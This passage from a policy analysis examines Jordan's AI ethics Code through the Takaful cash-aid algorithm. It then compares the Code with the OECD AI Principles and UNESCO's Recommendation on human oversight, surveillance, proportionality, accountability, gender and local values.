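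The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2024) calls Takaful "an automated cash transfer program", but automation doesn't have to involve AI, and Human Rights Watch couldn't establish whether Takaful's algorithm uses it. Alex Hanna of the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the government's technical description, couldn't tell whether staff set the algorithm's weights by hand or the software learned them from data.

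The answer matters because the Code's definition of AI includes learning from errors over time. Takaful clearly makes predictions and supports decisions, but a formula whose weights change only when staff change them doesn't learn this way. The Fund could therefore argue that the Code doesn't apply. That would be a poor reason to ignore it, since a family that loses its income suffers equally under either kind of formula. The Fund can still follow the principles voluntarily, and as a public agency it should expect the government to want that.

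Under the Code, the data used by an AI system should be accurate and complete. Takaful's application form made it hard to provide such data. The Fund told Human Rights Watch that it had limited applicants' declared expenses to about 20% above their income because many people had reported high expenses and no income. Several applicants said the website rejected any expenses above income.

Abdelhameed, a coffee shop worker in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month and spent about 460, with occasional help from siblings abroad. Even under the Fund's version of the rule, he could declare only 300 dinars of expenses. To declare all 460, he would have had to claim an income of about 383 dinars. That would have made him appear richer in his application, because the algorithm uses the declared income when it is higher than its own estimate. He under-reported his expenses instead. The Fund did have a problem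 with implausible applications, but it would have done better to ask applicants how they covered the gap between their income and spending.

**Transparency.** The Fund sent unsuccessful applicants a message saying they were "not among the poorest". It described the main indicators to Human Rights Watch but would not disclose the full list or the weights, which it said were for internal use and "constantly changing".

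Secrecy has some justification, because people adapt to the rules. One activist in the village of Burbaita had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name to improve their owners' chances of receiving aid. The Code doesn't clearly require publishing every weight, but it does call for understandable explanations and for error rates. The Fund could tell a family that its car and electricity use had lowered its ranking without publishing the whole formula.

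The algorithm counts only a household's Jordanian members. Jordanian women generally can't pass their citizenship to their children, so the algorithm treats most families of women with foreign husbands as households of one. Hiba, a Jordanian with a Syrian husband and three children, received two payments of 136 dinars under an emergency round of Takaful in 2020 but didn't qualify for later rounds.

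This looks like a clear case of transferring exclusionary practices from society to AI, which the Code prohibits. The Fund can't change the citizenship law, but that doesn't mean its cash aid formula must ignore Hiba's children. The emergency round had admitted families like hers. The formula does give some priority to households headed by women.

The Fund replied that no single indicator excludes a family except owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars, and that about a quarter of recipients own cars. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes. According to the government's technical description, a World Bank simulation found that the method estimates household poverty well. Takaful may well help poor people on average, but these replies don't answer Hiba's complaint, because a formula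 that is accurate on average can still count her family wrongly every time.

A rejected family can appeal to the Fund online, by telephone or at a branch, and the Fund visits homes to check information. The family can therefore reach a person, as the Code's rule on human intervention requires. But the Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees assigned to Takaful. Even if all of them had worked only on appeals, each would have had to settle nearly five every working day. The Fund reported a response rate of 98%, but that figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the appeals. In a 2020 survey by the Fund and UNICEF, 75% of applicants didn't know they could complain about the registration process.

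A family could also try the complaints channel the Ministry proposed in the Code, if it is operating. Under the Code, the Ministry could only assess the damage and urge the Fund to reconsider; it could not make the Fund pay. A lawsuit would need a basis in another law.

The family's prospects depend largely on what went wrong. If the registry still lists a car the family has sold, they can have the record corrected and ask the Fund to rank them again. Hiba had no false record to correct, but she appealed anyway. She recalled an employee telling her that her children were not Jordanian, "so we give you once and that's enough." She could quote the Code's rule against exclusionary practices in another complaint, but the Code would not legally require the Fund to change its formula.

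## How the Code compares with the OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019, before Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship drafted the Code. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was finishing its Recommendation while the drafting committee worked. Jordan belongs to UNESCO but not to the OECD.

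### The two international texts

The OECD AI Principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The five principles concern inclusive growth and sustainable development; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The document also makes five recommendations to governments on subjects such as research funding and preparing workers for change. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to implement it.

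The OECD changed its definition of AI in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, partly because of generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content). The 2024 revision addressed misinformation and deliberate misuse. It also called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves badly. The Code predates both changes and has no equivalent provision.

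UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted on 23 November 2021, is much longer. It contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including data, gender, education and health. UNESCO addressed it mainly to governments and recommended that they apply it voluntarily.

### Jordan's part in each

Jordan does not appear to adhere to the OECD AI Principles. The founding signatories listed in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) were the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD now counts 47 adherents. Of these, 42 are its current members and the four founding signatories still outside the organisation. The other five joined later, and there is no known announcement that Jordan is one of them.

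*Responsible Innovation and Technology Governance under the OECD Framework*, an article by Jordan's technology industry association, int@j, discusses the OECD's work on trustworthy AI, so it would have been a natural place to mention any Jordanian adherence to the OECD AI Principles. The only adherence it describes is to the OECD's declaration on international investment and multinational enterprises.

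Jordan's part in the UNESCO text is also unclear. According to Jordan News' *Ministry to draft national charter on artificial intelligence ethics*, the Ministry said in December 2021 that Jordan "took part in formulating" the text, but gave no details. A group of experts had written the first draft, which governments then discussed at an intergovernmental meeting. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records 102 member states at that meeting, just over half the membership, so Jordan's membership does not prove that it attended. Jordan may well have attended and commented, but nobody has traced any clause to it.

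### How much the Ministry borrowed

The Code cites UNESCO and does not mention the OECD, but its definition of AI is closer to the OECD's. Both definitions cover systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, have some autonomy, and affect "real or virtual environments". The OECD used that wording until 2023, when it replaced "real" with "physical". UNESCO used "material and virtual environments". The Ministry had already used "real or virtual environments" in the 2020 AI Policy, which the cabinet approved eleven months before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation.

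The Code's aims also echo the OECD's wording. The Ministry wanted principles that promote "the rule of law, human rights, democratic values, diversity", and the OECD's May 2019 press release listed the same four items in the same order. UNESCO's values and principles address similar topics but do not use the phrase "democratic values".

The shared wording is good evidence that OECD language reached the Code, but not that anyone at the Ministry copied it from the OECD. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed principles based on the OECD's in June 2019, and the phrases spread widely. The Ministry's committee also used software to look for principles that most countries share, which would tend to find stock phrases like these. The OECD's official texts exist only in English and French, so somebody had to translate the words into Arabic first.

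In slides from December 2025, the Ministry said the Code accords with the OECD principles, the UNESCO Recommendation, European Union guidelines, and a Stanford University text on the ethics of AI and robotics, probably an entry in its online encyclopedia of philosophy. This does not establish that the Code was derived from the OECD principles, because the slides came more than three years after the Code and the Ministry claimed only that the texts accord.

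UNESCO's influence on the Code is easier to show. The Recommendation's first value is "respect, protection and promotion of human rights and fundamental freedoms", and the Code's first point concerns respecting, protecting and promoting the same things. That wording is common in human rights documents, so it proves little on its own. The word "interconnected" is stronger evidence because few drafters would choose it independently. The Recommendation's fourth value is living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies", and under the Code, AI should help people live in a "safe, just, interconnected" society.

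The Ministry was less careful in summarising the UNESCO Recommendation, which it described as a global agreement that calls for legislative measures. But UNESCO recommended "whatever legislative or other measures may be required", on a voluntary basis. The omission is odd, because the full wording would have supported the Ministry's choice of a code without penalties.

### The principles side by side

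| The Code | Closest OECD principle | Closest UNESCO value or principle |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity and society | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Human rights and dignity; just and interconnected societies; human oversight |
| Inclusiveness and justice | Inclusive growth; the fairness part of the human rights principle | Diversity and inclusiveness; fairness and non-discrimination |
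| Privacy and data | The privacy part of the human rights principle | Privacy and data protection |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Responsibility and accountability | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability; human oversight |
| Reliability | Robustness, security and safety | Safety and security |
| Integrity and non-fakeness | None; partly transparency | None |
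| Environment and sustainability | Inclusive growth and sustainable development | Environment and ecosystems; sustainability |

The headings match well, apart from integrity. The duties under them differ more, and most of the important differences are with UNESCO.

### Human oversight and life-and-death decisions

The UNESCO Recommendation makes human oversight a separate principle, while the Code has one point about a right to human intervention and a brief call for human control in the metaverse. UNESCO's most useful rule on oversight appears under transparency. It says that when a decision affects people's rights, they should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a designated member of staff who can "review and correct the decision". This would close the gap in the Code that lets an official approve every rejection without reading the file. The OECD Principles are less specific,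 calling for a capacity for human oversight and for information that helps people challenge a result.

UNESCO also recommended that people generally not leave life-and-death decisions to AI, and that a human make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse. Neither the Code nor the OECD text has such a rule.

If a hospital used a program to decide which patients get its last intensive care beds, a patient should have a right to human intervention under the Code. That right is of little use to a patient who is unconscious, or whose family does not know that a program made the choice. The UNESCO rule would require a doctor to make the final decision whether or not anyone asked. The Ministry could have adopted this rule with little burden, since it applies to few systems.

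### Surveillance and proportionality

UNESCO clearly opposed using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, which usually means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The Code does not mention social scoring, and the only surveillance it bans is intrusive monitoring.

A city that recorded the face and movements of everyone who crossed its centre would almost certainly be carrying out mass surveillance in UNESCO's sense. The Code's wording would still let the city argue, though weakly, that it respected private life because officials looked at the recordings only after a crime. The Ministry knew the UNESCO text and had security authorities among its partners, so the omission may have been deliberate, though no drafting record shows this.

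The UNESCO rule shouldn't get too much credit either, because member states could adopt the Recommendation and continue to use AI for this kind of surveillance. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some members are known to use AI this way.

Proportionality is the biggest omission from the Code. Under the UNESCO principle, anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to show that the method suits a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary, respects human rights and rests on sound science. A school that wanted to record attendance with face recognition would have to explain why a paper register was not good enough. The Code has many rules for building and running AI systems well, but none that requires anyone to ask whether to use AI at all. This is perhaps to be expected, since the Ministry wrote the Code partly to encourage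 adoption.

UNESCO also used proportionality to deal with conflicts between principles. Under its Recommendation, any limit on a human right should have a basis in law and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The Code has no method for settling such conflicts, although it creates several, such as the one between children's privacy and automated monitoring for their safety. The OECD asks readers to treat its principles as complementary and consider them as a whole, which doesn't settle conflicts between them either.

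### Who is responsible

On accountability, the Code's reference to "natural persons" is narrower than either international text. The UNESCO Recommendation says it should always be possible to attribute responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". "Physical persons" means natural persons, so the Ministry may have adopted that half of the phrase and dropped "legal entities", which covers companies. The OECD makes "AI actors" accountable according to their roles, and defines them to include organisations as well as individuals.

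Both versions fit the Code's other accountability clause, which does mention institutions. A court or ministry would have good reason to interpret the Code in light of these versions, particularly because the Ministry described the Code as in line with UNESCO's recommendations.

UNESCO also called for protecting whistle-blowers. The Code does not mention this, although it relies heavily on individual conscience. An engineer who reports that her employer has hidden a dangerous fault needs protection if the employer can dismiss her for it.

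### Women and the environment

The UNESCO Recommendation devotes a policy area to gender and includes women and girls among the groups whose needs AI developers should consider. The OECD principles mention reducing gender inequality. The Code mentions gender only in its opening legal section, in a list of possible grounds for bias. Its principles cover marginalised groups and people with disabilities but do not mention women. The general ban on exclusionary practices protects women too, and a longer list would not have changed the Takaful formula. But the Code would not remind a developer who uses it as a checklist to compare results for men and women.

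The Code does better on the environment, with a full principle that covers energy use and carbon emissions. The OECD text in force in 2022 mentioned protecting natural environments, but the OECD added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability only in 2024. UNESCO went further than either by making the environment one of its four values and calling on everyone involved to prevent the unsustainable use of natural resources. That would cover water, which the Ministry left out.

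### What the Code adds

The metaverse section has no counterpart in the other two texts, although both define AI broadly enough to include systems that act in virtual environments. The rules against monopoly and exaggerated claims do have precedents. UNESCO warned that a few companies could come to control cultural content, data and markets, and the OECD recommends that governments encourage competition. The OECD also expects developers to provide information about a system's limitations as well as its capabilities. The Ministry turned these concerns into direct rules against monopolising AI and overstating what it can do. The rule against overstatement is worth copying, because customers can check a claim about a product more easily than they can check compliance with most of the Code's other principles.

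The most distinctive addition is the use of religion and Jordanian custom as sources of ethics. Neither international text does this.

There is a good argument for grounding the Code in local values. The Code has no penalties, so it depends on voluntary compliance, and people are more likely to follow rules they recognise as their own. A lender who has never heard of the OECD may have strong religious views about cheating the poor. UNESCO accepted part of this argument in the preamble to its Recommendation, noting that low- and middle-income countries have had too small a voice in the debate on AI ethics, which risks neglecting local knowledge and value systems. It also warned that AI could disrupt local ethical standards. Arab governments have since taken up the theme together through the Arab League's educational, cultural and scientific organisation (ALECSO), whose Charter on AI Ethics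 includes respect for cultural diversity and digital sovereignty alongside fairness and privacy.

Custom could limit the rights that the Code promises. Customs often favour the people with the most influence over them, and women, religious minorities and dissenters may have had little part in making them. The Code's section on risks strengthens this concern. There, the Ministry describes the purpose of ethics as securing "fundamental rights and societal constants that cannot be waived", but does not explain what these constants are or who decides. Because neither rights nor constants can be waived, the phrase offers no way to choose between them when they conflict.

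A public employment office might use a program to match people with jobs. If the program learned from past applications that few women accept night shifts far from home, it could stop showing them such jobs. The office might defend this as respect for family custom. A woman who wanted the higher night wage would call it exclusion, and she would be right under the Code's ban on carrying exclusionary practices into AI. The ban should prevail over the Code's reference to custom because the ban is specific and the reference is only a general statement of where the principles come from, but she would have to make that argument herself.

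The UNESCO Recommendation handles the same problem better by leaving individuals and groups free to define a good quality of life for themselves, as long as their definition doesn't violate human rights or dignity. The Ministry could add a similar sentence to the Code and keep its references to religion and tradition. This would preserve most of the benefit of grounding the Code in local values, because the argument for doing so doesn't require custom to override anyone's rights.

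### Following up

The OECD follows up mainly by collecting and publishing information. Its Digital Policy Committee must report on the OECD Recommendation within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that. The OECD also runs an online policy database covering more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. One entry, the OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the UNESCO text. The database helps governments compare policies, but they can't use it to check whether, for example, a bank in Amman tests its lending program.

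Jordan's adherence to the investment declaration may be more useful in practice. According to int@j, under the OECD's 2023 guidelines for multinational companies, technology businesses should check for harm linked to their products, including harm to human rights. A contact point at Jordan's Ministry of Investment handles cases about companies' conduct. Someone harmed by a multinational's AI could try to bring a case there, although the contact point was still developing its grievance procedures when int@j described it.

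UNESCO launched two tools in December 2022, four months after the cabinet approved the Code. The Ethical Impact Assessment is for AI systems, and the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is for whole countries. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the readiness assessment with a national team from government, universities, business and civil society. They examine the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. The assessment leads to a country report and a plan for improvement, without ranking the country.

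The questions are more searching than those in the Code's own compliance section. They include whether the national AI strategy has a budget for its measures, whether anyone has assessed its effectiveness, and whether it requires impact assessments before certain uses of AI. In the foreword, Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, wrote that the Recommendation is based on the belief that self-regulation is insufficient. That belief is in tension with the Ministry's argument in the Code that ethics can influence people more than laws do.

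No UNESCO readiness report on Jordan could be found, though other Arab countries have them. Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority's *UNESCO Launches Global Report on Bahrain’s AI Readiness* (2025) announced Bahrain's in November 2025, and Muscat Daily's *Unesco* (2026) reported the release of Oman's in March 2026. The Ministry's December 2025 slides describe a domestic project that measured the AI readiness of 18 public bodies. They list its results as more than 3,000 trained employees, 45 workshops, 400 proposed or planned "transformation" projects and a 26% rise in awareness of AI. These figures concern the government's capacity to use AI, and the slides give none for complaints, error rates or compliance with the Code.

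The National Aid Fund, which runs Takaful, was not among the 18 bodies. A UNESCO assessment would be more likely to cover the Fund, because one of the general questions is whether the government tells people when AI systems profile them or make decisions about them in public services. To answer this for Jordan, the assessors would have to find out whether Takaful's formula learns from data, which Human Rights Watch could not establish.
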